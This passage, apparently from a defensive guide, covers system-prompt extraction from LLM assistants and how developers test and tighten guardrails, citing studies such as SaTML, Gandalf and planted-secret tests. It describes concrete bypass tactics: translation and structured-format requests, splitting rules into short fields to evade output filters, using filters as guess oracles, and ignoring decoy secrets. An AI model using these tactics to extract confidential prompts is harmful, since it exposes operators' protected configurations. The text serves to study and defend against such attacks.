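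There is good evidence that JustAsk can recover real prompts. Claude Code includes a helper agent called Explore, which searches files. Another group had recovered Explore's prompt from Claude Code's published software package, and JustAsk's version had a similarity of 0.94 to that text. Both versions contained the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files. Similarity was lower for other products with known prompts, at 0.89 for Grok, 0.87 for Google's Gemini command-line tool and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex.

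Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt. This supports using the consistency score to estimate accuracy when a prompt exists, but it can't show what happens when there isn't one. They acknowledge that for models without a public prompt, the score measures agreement, not accuracy. The result for the 41 models therefore shows that they all described themselves fairly consistently, but not that they all leaked their prompts.

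Developers who test their own applications can use an adaptive tester like JustAsk to choose the attempts, then compare the replies with the prompt they wrote, so they don't need the consistency score.

### Two instructions against disclosure

Zheng and colleagues used known prompts to test two kinds of protective instruction. One told the model not to share its configuration. The other, about 2,500 characters long, described the types of attack in JustAsk's collection and told the model to refuse if it recognised one. The table gives the similarity between the extracted text and the known prompt, so lower is better for the defender.

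| Model | No instruction | "Do not reveal" | Attack types described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, and the detailed one by 18.4%. On Claude, similarity rose slightly with the plain instruction.

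These percentages may understate how well the instructions worked. The known prompts were built from texts that JustAsk had extracted from the same models earlier. If those texts mostly described habits from training, a model could produce something similar without disclosing anything. Part of the remaining 0.587 may therefore be similarity that no instruction could remove. Counting disclosed rules or planting a secret would have distinguished disclosure from similarity.

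The detailed instruction also had an advantage because it described the strategies the tester used. A tester with a new strategy might do better against it.

### A planted secret in 363 models

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it. They counted a model as leaking only if that exact string appeared in a reply, so they didn't have to judge whether extracted text was real. The tester was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a human researcher steered it for part of the study. After each attempt, the software showed the agent the model's reply, with the string blanked out, and whether the attempt had worked.

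The researchers took 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue in October 2026. Once a model leaked, they dropped it and moved on to the rest:

| Stage | Models |
|---|---|
| Leaked to prepared techniques | 234 |
| Leaked to techniques the agent found in research papers | 2 |
| Leaked to the agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| Leaked to the agent with a human steering it | 1 |
| Did not leak | 50 |
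| Could not be tested | 17 |

The researchers found that 296 models leaked, or 86% of those they could test. Prepared techniques accounted for most of the leaks, but a test using only those techniques would have missed 62 vulnerable models. Of the 59 models that leaked to the agent working alone, 50 did so when it asked for a translated, paraphrased or localised version of the instructions, often in less common languages. A longer fixed list with more languages might have caught many of these without an adaptive tester.

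The 50 models that did not reveal the string include many of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the steered stage, the agent held about 2,700 conversations with the remaining models and got the string from only one. This suggests these models protect such a string much better than older ones. But Serpa and colleagues rightly conclude only that their attempts failed. They also saw one of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, refuse in ways that might let a tester work out the string by comparing refusals.

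The study provides less evidence about ordinary system prompts. The string had no meaning, and a model might guard a password more carefully or a refund rule less carefully. The models were also tested without filters. A filter that searched outputs for the string would have blocked every recorded leak, since only unaltered copies of the string counted as leaks. But an adaptive tester would have noticed the blocks and asked for the string in another form.

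### The SaTML contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which attackers changed their requests after each reply. It was held at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security, and 163 teams registered to defend a secret, attack other teams' secrets, or both. The secret was a string of six random letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Defenders could add instructions to the prompt, filter the replies with a short Python program, and filter them again with a language model. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences after checking that the models could still answer ordinary questions.

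The attackers could first practise on each defence as much as they liked, with secrets that changed. In the scored phase, the secret stayed the same and each new conversation lost them points.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, although only 4% of the 137,063 recorded conversations ended with a correct guess. This low rate gave the defenders little protection because attackers could keep trying. Attackers succeeded in about 7% of conversations in which they sent several messages, compared with about 3% of those in which they sent only one. The extra messages may have helped, but better teams may also have been more likely to send them.

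All three winning defences put decoy secrets in the system prompt. One of the winning attack teams kept getting the same strings however it asked, and concluded that they were decoys. It then told the model to ignore them until the real secret came out. JustAsk would have treated those repeated answers as evidence of a successful extraction.

Attackers also worked around the filters. Some filters changed the case of letters, which spoiled the secret because its capitalisation mattered. The attackers then had the model describe each character separately, including whether it was a capital. Other attackers used a filter to check their guesses. The application replied differently when the output contained the true secret, so they could confirm a guess without using one of their ten official tries. Jiang and colleagues found the same weakness in the e-mail assistant.

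Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, even though GPT-3.5 followed the defenders' instructions better. One defending team explained that GPT-3.5 was harder to get the secret from, but could also follow more complicated instructions for disguising the secret in its output. Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily but usually changed it only slightly, so a filter could still catch it.

Both models are old, and a six-character secret differs from a full system prompt. The defenders knew exactly which string to look for, whereas a developer hiding a refund policy has to recognise it in any wording. But an attacker can extract six characters one at a time, which would be slow for a prompt of several thousand words.

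People also did better than automated search in part of Nasr and colleagues' study. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. A developer can run a smaller contest with colleagues who didn't write the guardrail. They could practise on a copy of the configuration with different planted secrets, then get a fixed number of conversations with the real one. The developer should report that number with the result, because a guardrail that holds for 20 conversations may still fail over 2,000.

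## Turning a successful attempt into a tighter rule

When a tester gets past the guardrail, the developer can easily block that exact message, but this does little good because an attacker can reword it. A useful fix also blocks similar attempts that the developer hasn't seen and lets ordinary messages through.

Suppose a tester sends Northgate Bank's assistant 400 attempts, 50 from each of eight attack families. The assistant has an input classifier and an output filter that blocks any reply sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. Forty attempts produce leaks, so the attack success rate is 10%. Of the 40, 36 ask for an answer in a structured format such as a configuration file, three ask for a translation, and one sets up a fictional scenario. The other five families produce no leaks.

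### Finding the check that failed

The developer first reproduces the leaks by resending all 40 attempts to the same version of the application. This shows how often each one works, which determines how many times to rerun it after the fix. An input rule needs less testing because it gives the same result each time for a given message.

The developer then reads the log to see which check should have stopped each leak. The input classifier gave the 36 format requests low scores because customers often ask for information in a particular format. The output filter was better placed to catch these leaks, but the model had split each hidden rule into short labelled fields. The refund rule came out as "refund", "late fee" and "customer asks twice", all shorter than five words.

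A log can also make it look as if the wrong check stopped an attack. For *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built a mock assistant whose only defences were usage limits, including a maximum of five requests per second. Nothing in it could recognise an extraction attempt, yet an automated scan found no system prompt leaks, compared with three on an undefended version. The scanner had sent requests so fast that the rate limit cut it off. When Maiorano sent a separate set of 60 attacks more slowly, the assistant blocked none of them. A developer who reruns hundreds of old bypasses at full speed could credit a new rule with blocking attacks that a rate limit stopped.

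### Naming the feature the attempts share

The next step is to find what the bypasses have in common. All 36 include a request for a structured format, but only 23 mention the assistant's instructions. The other 13 attach the request to an ordinary question about fees, so a rule that looks for mentions of instructions would miss them.

The failed attempts in the same family are useful too. In the 14 format requests that didn't leak, the model copied whole sentences into the format and the output filter caught them. This suggests that the short fields let the other 36 get past the filter, so the developer can base the rule on either the format in the request or the fragments in the reply.

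The feature is easy to describe too narrowly or too broadly. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had GPT-5 write rules for detecting dangerous actions by AI agents. Some rules stuck too closely to an example. One about putting a metal fork in a microwave, for instance, could miss other hazardous objects. Others were so abstract ("microwave may cause a fire hazard") that they didn't identify the risky action and would cause more false alarms. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check such rules.

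A good description can cover many failures. *AgentGuard* (2026) condensed 461 findings about failures by coding agents into 15 rules. Writing a separate rule for each finding would have made the list much longer and harder to maintain.

### Five widths of rule

Before anyone writes a rule, a colleague writes new format requests until 50 of them have made the model leak its system prompt, and doesn't show them to the person who will write the rule. The developer also collects 5,000 ordinary messages. The table shows invented results for five widths of rule, with two versions of the pattern. For the output check, the last column counts harmless replies that the rule blocked.

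| Rule | Known bypasses blocked (of 36) | New bypasses blocked (of 50) | False alarms (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text: the 36 messages themselves | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword: the names of the two commonest formats | 25 | 21 | 14 |
| Narrow pattern: a format plus a word for the assistant's instructions | 23 | 27 | 2 |
| Broad pattern: any request for a structured format | 36 | 47 | 160 |
| Embedding threshold: close in meaning to a known bypass | 36 | 34 | 45 |
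| Output check: all the key words of a hidden rule, in any order | 35 | 46 | 6 |

The column of known bypasses is almost worthless for choosing between these rules. The exact-text rule gets full marks there and stops nothing new.

The narrow pattern blocks 54% of the new bypasses and almost no customers, while the broad pattern blocks 94% but refuses 160 of 5,000 ordinary messages, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If those 160 came from a group of only 180 customers who asked for a structured format, perhaps to get their transactions as a spreadsheet, the broad pattern refuses 89% of that group and has more or less removed a feature of the product. The developer needs to test each rule on plenty of harmless messages that resemble the attack, because a random sample may contain very few.

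The output check does best overall. For the refund rule, it blocks any reply that contains "refund", "late fee" and "twice", whatever the order or punctuation. Its six false alarms are apologies to customers whom the bank owed a refund after charging them a late fee twice. The four new bypasses it misses use "2" instead of "twice". The developer could add the numeral, but would then have to repeat the false alarm test, since many replies contain a 2.

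If the bank adds the output check and reruns the original 400 attempts, five leak: one format request, the three translations and the fictional scenario. That attack success rate of 1.25% is too optimistic because the developer wrote the rule after seeing those 36 bypasses. In a fresh set, about 72% of the 50 format requests would get past the old checks, and the new rule would miss 8% of those, leaving about three leaks. Adding the four leaks from other families gives seven in 400, or about 1.7%.

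The four remaining leaks also matter more than their number suggests, because an attacker who can no longer use formats can ask for translations instead, and only one has to work.

### Evidence on rule width

Published tests support the low score for wording-based rules. Maiorano wrote eight text patterns for typical attack phrases, and they stopped every system prompt leak in a scan with a fixed set of 17 attacks. On a larger set, they blocked only two of eight extraction attempts. Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each of the eight in five ways, and the patterns blocked none of the 40 new versions. The samples are small and all the rewordings came from one model, but this is direct evidence about prompt extraction.

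Writing more patterns may not help much. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested 75 handwritten patterns covering ten categories of prompt injection. They were right 99.2% of the time when they flagged a message, but caught only 14.1% of the attacks.

The best published result for an output rule comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a system prompt and had an adaptive tester attack it with ten attempts per round. An input check that combined patterns with a classifier gave up the secrets in round 39. An output filter that blocked any reply containing pieces of the prompt lasted all 500 rounds in each of three runs, with no leaks. So did a version that combined the filter with the other defences. (Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make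 30,000.)

That zero is partly a result of how the test measured leaks. The filter and the leak score both looked for exact text, and the score counted only the secrets, the assistant's name and runs of at least seven words from the prompt. A translated rule could therefore have passed the filter without counting as a leak. *PSM* (2025) tested a five-word filter on attempts from the Raccoon collection and on a multilingual version of them. On one set of system prompts, leak rates were 3% to 18% with the original attempts and 11% to 48% with the multilingual ones. The bank's new output check has the same weakness, because its key words are in English.

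### Deriving rules from failed tests

Maiorano's other study, *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), automates the step from bypass to rule. Its rules search the logs that a company's security team monitors and raise an alert when something matches, but they don't block messages. They run in security information and event management (SIEM) software.

Maiorano ran 17 attacks against a deliberately vulnerable assistant, and eight succeeded. Two of the 17 targeted the system prompt. Each attack belongs to a category from OWASP's list. For every successful attack, a program looks up the category in a library of 23 handwritten templates and produces a rule from the matching template. The template's detection pattern was written for the whole category and doesn't incorporate the attack's wording. The same finding therefore always produces the same rule, and a category without a template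 produces none.

The test set is locked so that a developer can't improve a score by quietly dropping the hard attacks. Every attack has a permanent identifier, and anyone who changes an attack must give it a new identifier and keep the old one on record. Maiorano also publishes a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if someone edited the contents.

Each rule also includes a reference to the finding behind it, which leads back to the original attack. If the rule starts blocking customers' requests months later and nobody remembers why it exists, the developer can look up the attack, switch the rule off and resend the attack to see whether another check now stops it. Without the reference, the developer would probably leave the rule in place for fear of reopening the vulnerability.

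To see whether the rules worked on new attacks, Maiorano tried the ones for jailbreaks and prompt injection on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The first version used only keywords and flagged none of the 50, because it looked for typical jailbreak phrases and most AdvBench requests are written in plain prose. Maiorano then added 19 terms such as "malware" and "phishing", along with patterns that pair a verb such as "create" with a harmful object. The new rules flagged 30 of the 50.

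Maiorano calls the 50 requests held-out, but they were held out only for the first result. The second version was a response to the rules' failure on those same requests, so 30 out of 50 probably overstates how well it would do on others. Developers can easily do the same by revising a rule until it catches the unseen bypasses. Those bypasses then belong with the known ones, and the next test needs new ones.

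The rules did worse again in OpenSearch, a real log-search system, where they fired on 15 of the 50. OpenSearch couldn't interpret a symbol that marks the edge of a word, and it treated capital and small letters as different. The same rules fired on seven of 50 requests from a second collection, HarmBench. HarmBench covers subjects that the rules don't target, which explains part of the difference.

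Eight rules for ordinary web attacks stopped matching anything in OpenSearch, so their false positive rate on 50 harmless web requests was zero, which Maiorano rightly reports as a fault. A developer can catch such faults by sending a known bypass through the live system after each release and checking that the right rule fires.

The jailbreak rules in OpenSearch wrongly flagged two of 26 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 7.7%. With so few messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 24%. Maiorano also chose messages that were easy to confuse with attacks, such as a request to explain phishing for staff training, so the rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower.

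### Letting a model write the rules

Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, revised in 2026, went further and had a language model write each rule as soon as a failure occurred. The system works as follows:

1. Each message first passes through the input rules learned so far.
2. If no rule blocks it, the protected model writes a reply, and a judge model, GPT-4o, reads the request and reply together.
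3. If the judge finds the reply harmful, the system withholds it and sends the exchange to GPT-4 Turbo.
4. GPT-4 Turbo writes a new input rule, either a text pattern or an embedding threshold, which takes effect without anyone approving it.

Slater started the system with no rules and sent it the 520 requests in AdvBench, repeating the experiment five times. The system wrote about 240 rules per trial, and the overall attack success rate was 0.27%.

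That figure is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because the judge checks every reply they let through. Slater acknowledges that the rate would have stayed low without the rules. In an average trial, the rules blocked 278 of the 520 requests, or 53%. Their main benefit is speed. Checking a message against them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second.

In a separate experiment, Slater had the system learn 159 rules from half of AdvBench, then froze them and tested them on the other half. The rules blocked 178 of the 260 requests (68.5%). The judge stopped 81 of the rest, and one got through. The rules also blocked six of 260 harmless requests (2.3%).

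Even 68.5% may be optimistic, since both halves came from the same collection. Slater says the study did not test how well the rules carry over to a different collection, and Fomin's experiments with held-out datasets suggest they would do worse. Only 45 of the 159 rules fired on any of the unseen attacks. Each of the other 114 may match little more than the request that prompted it.

Slater's sample rules have the problems that Xiao and colleagues describe. One rule, about picking locks, matches little besides that exact phrase after words such as "how to". Another, written in response to a request about teaching children to use firearms, would also match a parent asking how to teach children gun safety.

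Slater also tested the two types of rule separately. With only text patterns, the system blocked 279 of the 520 requests at the input and had a false positive rate of 5%. With only embedding thresholds, it blocked 36 of the 520 and no harmless requests. The thresholds in the examples are 0.85 and 0.90, so these rules probably required a close match to the original request. A lower threshold would presumably catch more attacks but cause some false alarms.

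Slater points out that attackers could also exploit an automatic system by sending requests designed to provoke overly broad rules, so that the guardrail starts refusing ordinary customers. Slater's system includes a screen where people can review rules and switch them off, but the study didn't test this kind of attack.

### What carries over to prompt extraction

Both rule-writing studies tested their rules on harmful requests, so their detection rates probably don't apply to prompt extraction. Their methods of organising the work apply equally well, since identifiers, locked test sets and frozen rules don't depend on what the attacker wants.

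Input rules are likely to do worse against extraction than against requests for malware. A request for malware usually has to mention malware or something close to it, which a pattern can match. Neither the 19 terms Maiorano added nor a similar list of words about system prompts would catch the bank's 13 questions about fees.

Output rules should do better, because the developer knows exactly what text to protect. Slater needed a judge model because nobody can list every harmful reply, but the bank can list its hidden rules and search replies for their key words. It might still add a judge to catch translations and paraphrases, and use the judge's findings to improve the simpler rules, as Slater did, though the new rules would check replies instead of requests.

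### Regression sets and release

Once the bank has chosen a rule, it adds the 36 bypasses to its regression set, the collection of past bypasses and false alarms that it reruns after every change. It also adds the six apologies that the output check wrongly blocked, because a later attempt to catch more leaks could easily block similar messages. It adds the 50 newer bypasses too, because it used them to choose the rule. The bank should rerun the whole set after changing models as well as after editing a rule, because a new model may lay out the same answer differently.

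A regression set can only show that old holes are still closed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed 15 incidents in a deployed AI agent system. The existing audit could not have fully prevented any of them, and 12 involved a kind of problem it had never covered. The guards the team then added were at least partly effective against a repeat of 13 of the 15. The bank will therefore need new attempts from testers as well as reruns.

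*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle of this kind, which the security company Sangfor has used on a commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail is a small classifier that detects harmful content, so the company retrains it instead of writing rules. A person first confirms the new threat and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training messages, roughly half of them harmless. When the threat is a new subject, the harmless half covers the same subject, so the classifier can't learn to block every message that mentions it.

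Sangfor releases the new version only if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one. The process takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 by hand, and it dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models that generate the examples handle such languages poorly. This is a bad sign for preventing extraction, because requests for translation into less common languages have worked well as attacks.

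The five-point allowance applies to each release, so small losses could add up. Six releases that each lost five points would all pass, despite a total drop of 30. Comparing each release with the best past score would prevent this. Losses didn't build up this way at Sangfor, where the score on the first threat was 96.7 when the company first dealt with it and 96.2 five versions later.

After release, the bank should watch how often the rule fires. A sudden rise could mean an attack or a new kind of false alarm. If the rule never fires, it may be broken, as Maiorano's web rules were, or another rule may already cover the same attempts. Slater suggests counting hits to find obsolete rules. But a rule against a rare extraction attack may go months without firing, so it would be safer to resend the original bypasses with the rule switched off before deleting it.

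Chance can also make rules come and go. In five runs of Maiorano's 17 attacks, the number that succeeded was 8, 8, 8, 10 and 8. If each run were a day's test, a program that rebuilt its rules from the latest results would add some on the fourth day and drop them on the fifth. Maiorano suggests deploying a rule only if the attack succeeds in some minimum number of runs. That makes sense for alerts but is risky for a guardrail against extraction, which also has to stop attempts that rarely work. Keeping a rule once a confirmed leak supports it would also prevent rules from being dropped by chance.

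### Removing the secret instead

All these rules are meant to stop the model from disclosing something it has been given. The bank could also take the secret out of the prompt. OWASP recommends this for credentials, and Deep and colleagues recommend it for secrets in general. Rewording the prompt to forbid disclosure is easier but leaves the secret where the model can repeat it.

Suppose the 40 leaks disclosed the refund rule, the internal reference and the instruction to send complaints to the branch manager. The bank deletes the reference because the assistant never uses it. It moves the refund rule into its own software, so the assistant passes on each customer's refund request and receives a yes or no. The complaints instruction has to stay in the prompt, but the bank decides that customers may know it and removes it from the list of protected items.

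If the tester now reruns the 400 attempts, the model may print its instructions as often as before, but none of the replies counts as a leak. This works for every family, including translations and untested families, and it causes no false alarms. When the bank reports the new result, it should say that part of the improvement comes from changing the definition of a leak.

If the bank's software returns "refused, approve on second request" instead of a plain no, the refund rule is back in text the model can repeat. A leaked password needs replacing as well as removing, because someone may already have copied it.

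If a company wants to protect the wording of the prompt itself, it can't remove that wording because the model needs it, so the company has to rely on output checks. Northgate Bank's secret could be removed from the prompt, but the bank should keep its old bypasses in the regression set in case someone later adds another secret.

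## False alarms on ordinary users

Northgate Bank's broad pattern blocked 160 of 5,000 harmless messages, and even its best rule blocked six harmless replies. A rule that matches more attack wordings usually matches more harmless ones too, because ordinary users often use the same words and ask for the same formats as attackers.

### Three harmless messages

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what it can do. An input check trained on extraction attempts may flag the question, since attackers also ask about the assistant's role. The output filter, which blocks any answer that repeats five or more words of the prompt in a row, could block the reply as well. The bank's prompt begins "You are Ada, the assistant of Northgate Bank". If the model introduces itself as "Ada, the assistant of Northgate Bank", it repeats six words in a row, and the filter blocks the answer. The bank can exempt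 that opening sentence from the filter once it notices the problem.

The narrow pattern from the previous section matches messages that contain a format plus a word for the assistant's instructions. It flagged only two of 5,000 messages to the bank, but it would also match a developer's request to a programming assistant for a configuration file with a field for a chatbot's instructions. Developers often make such requests.

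A text pattern meant to catch messages that tell the model to disregard its instructions would also match a novelist's request for help with a scene in which a captain tells the crew to ignore all earlier orders. To avoid this false alarm, a check would have to identify who is giving the order to whom, which a text pattern can't do.

Documents also trigger false alarms. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of the flagged texts contained language resembling instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands.

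### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one message in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and an input check has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. This share is called the precision of the check. If *p* is the share of messages that are attempts, known as the base rate, then

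Precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be only 9% even if the check caught all 100 attempts. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%, and so would a base rate of one in 100.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits this argument to Axelsson, who applied it to detecting intrusions into computer systems. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts came from true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that did no damage, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. A rule can therefore work as written and still produce mostly useless alerts.

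Attack detectors for language models also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two classifiers to detect prompt injection, which in their data includes attempts to obtain protected content. When one message in ten was an attack, 89% of the better classifier's alarms were real, but that share fell to 7% when one in 1,000 was an attack. For the other classifier, it fell from 81% to 4%.

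Precision matters most if someone has to read the alarms. When the check blocks messages automatically, the false positive rate affects customers. At a rate of 1% per message, a customer who sends ten messages has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99^10), if the errors are independent.

A published false positive rate, like recall, can look better than it should if the test messages resemble the training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a rival detection tool, makes this point about classifiers with reported rates below 1%. The results in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also favour the detectors, because the researchers set each cut-off for a 1% false positive rate on the same harmless messages they used for the evaluation.

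### Trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested whether guard models react to single words instead of meaning. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless messages to find words unusually common in attacks, such as "ignore". A language model and three people then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing these words. The resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 sentences, divided equally into those with one, two and three of the words.

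All four open guard models tested flagged more than 40% of the harmless sentences. One was from Protect AI, the company that made the classifier in LLM Guard and Vigil. When a user asked whether to ignore a warning in some code, this model put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and reported an attack.

Some newer guard models do much better on the same sentences. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reported these false positive rates, with the number of sentences out of 113 in brackets:

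| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% (2) | 5.3% (6) | 10.6% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.9% (1) | 3.5% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.9% (1) | 0.9% (1) | 2.7% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.7% (3) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Granite's rate clearly rises with the number of trigger words. WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 flag only two or three more sentences as trigger words are added, which could be chance. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model. These models mainly detect harmful content such as violence, so they should be less likely to react to the word "ignore" than a detector for extraction or prompt injection. Their low rates are therefore weak evidence that extraction detectors have improved.

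A low false positive rate can also mean that a guard hardly flags anything. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words into harmless requests for six kinds of assistant. The guard Fmops had no false positives for any of them, but it also missed every attack. The other guards' false positive rates varied so widely by application that a rate measured on one can be badly wrong for another. PromptGuard flagged 24% of the harmless requests to a programming assistant and all of those to a film assistant. Deepset flagged every harmless programming request but only 17% of those about travel.

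### Questions about security

Shire and Kim built a harder test from 1,472 harmless messages about subjects such as security and prompt design. They took 872 from public datasets of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. One message was a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attempts to change the assistant's role. A simple word-based classifier gave it an 85% probability of being an attack.

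The best classifier tested wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary messages, but 31% of harmless security-related messages from public datasets. Raising the cut-off didn't solve the problem, because many of the false alarms had high scores. In one training run, about a third of all the harmless security-related messages scored at least 0.9. A list of keywords and patterns flagged no ordinary messages in the main test, but 23% of the security-related ones.

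The usual remedy is to train the classifier on harmless messages that look like attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 such examples. The false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the messages they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on messages from public datasets. A developer who writes both the training examples and the test messages could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem is solved.

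Shire and Kim warn that these rates apply to difficult messages and don't predict the rate on everyday traffic. To estimate the everyday rate, the developer needs to know how often users ask about the subjects in those messages.

### The Gandalf trial

The security company Lakera measured both sides of this trade-off in a large experiment that used a secret in a system prompt. Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. It also sells guardrails, so it has an interest in showing that developers need more than an instruction in the prompt, but it published the data for others to check.

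Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players between 1 October and 7 November 2024. They randomly assigned each player one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks. The chatbot was a general assistant, summarised texts, or talked only about wizards. Players first faced an undefended model, then one with a short instruction to protect the password. After that came three stronger defences in random order, so that practice on one wouldn't always favour the same other one. In the general version, these were:

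- a word filter, which blocked messages containing "password" or "secret" and replies containing the password
- a judge model, which read the message and the reply and decided whether the player had extracted the password
- a long instruction, which described many tricks and told the model to refuse them

The last level combined all three. To compare defences, the researchers defined one measure for attackers and one for ordinary users:

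- **Attacker failure rate (AFR):** the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack.
- **Session completion rate (SCR):** the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the guardrail blocks nothing.

They then combined the two in a weighted score for the developer to maximise:

V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much the developer cares about ordinary users. The best guardrail blocks every message at λ = 0 and none at λ = 1.

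The researchers tested whether the three stronger defences stopped the same attacks. They took the last prompt from each session in two of the tasks, removed those that the short instruction stopped, and sent the rest to all three defences. Only 14.5% were blocked by all three. Each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed, which is a good reason to use several.

According to the paper, only 2.9% of players beat the combined level for the general assistant, 6.3% for the summariser and 6.4% for the wizard chatbot. These figures appear to include people who passed the earlier levels and then stopped playing. Between 58% and 100% of sessions failed, depending on the model and task, so players got the password in 42% of sessions with the weakest version.

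### How the choice of harmless messages changes the cost

Gandalf has no ordinary users, since every player is trying to get the password. Pfister and colleagues therefore measured false positives on two other sets of messages. One was a random sample of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset. The other was a set of 60 borderline prompts that they wrote to trigger the defences by mistake, such as requests to spell a word, explain a cipher or give advice on protecting passwords. The table gives the false positive rates for GPT-4o-mini as a general assistant:

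| Defence | Ordinary prompts | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word filter | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Judge model | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Long instruction | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| All three combined | 2.2% | 32.2% |

The same combined guardrail wrongly blocks one message in 45 on one test set and one in three on a set of borderline messages. A developer needs to know what share of an application's messages are borderline to estimate its overall rate. If 5% are borderline, the overall rate is about 3.7%. On an IT help desk where half are, it would be about 17%. The borderline figure is imprecise because the test set is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 46%.

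*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect on precision. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the rest were all benign, 11.7% of one detector's alarms were real. That fell to 3.9% when the rest were all hard to tell from attacks.

Most of the false alarms on ordinary prompts in the Gandalf trial came from GPT-3.5, which was worse than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 at telling harmless prompts from attacks. With all three defences combined, its false positive rate was 11.0%. On the other two models, the word filter caused most of the false alarms, which a better chatbot wouldn't fix. The long instruction should cause fewer problems on newer models. When Pfister and colleagues tested it, GPT-4o-mini refused 11.9% of borderline prompts because of it, and GPT-4o refused none. All these models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to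 current ones.

### Shorter answers

A guardrail can also make answers worse without blocking any. Pfister and colleagues tested how instructions to protect the password changed models' answers to harmless prompts. The long instruction made the median answer about 15% shorter for GPT-4 and about 11% shorter for GPT-4o. The short instruction reduced length by 2% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-4o. The content of the answers also changed, as measured by embedding similarity.

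The session completion rate doesn't capture this effect, because every session still counts as complete. But shorter answers aren't always worse, and the researchers didn't have people rate them. A developer who adds a long confidentiality instruction should have someone compare a sample of answers from before and after the change, without knowing which are which.

### Combining checks

When a developer runs several checks, the simplest rule is to block a message if any check flags it. This catches the most attacks but also causes the most false alarms. Ten independent checks that each flag 0.5% of ordinary messages would together flag almost 5%. The opposite rule blocks a message only if every check flags it.

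Pfister and colleagues calculated the results of both rules for their three defences, using the borderline prompts as the harmless messages:

| Rule | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any check can block | 87% | 62% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| All checks must agree | 15% | 99% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Best combination found | – | – | 0.79 | 0.85 |

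The best combinations were rules that blocked some patterns of flags and allowed others. Three checks can produce eight patterns, which makes 256 rules possible. The researchers seem to have picked the best rules using the same messages they report scores on, only 60 of which were harmless, so the advantage may shrink on new messages.

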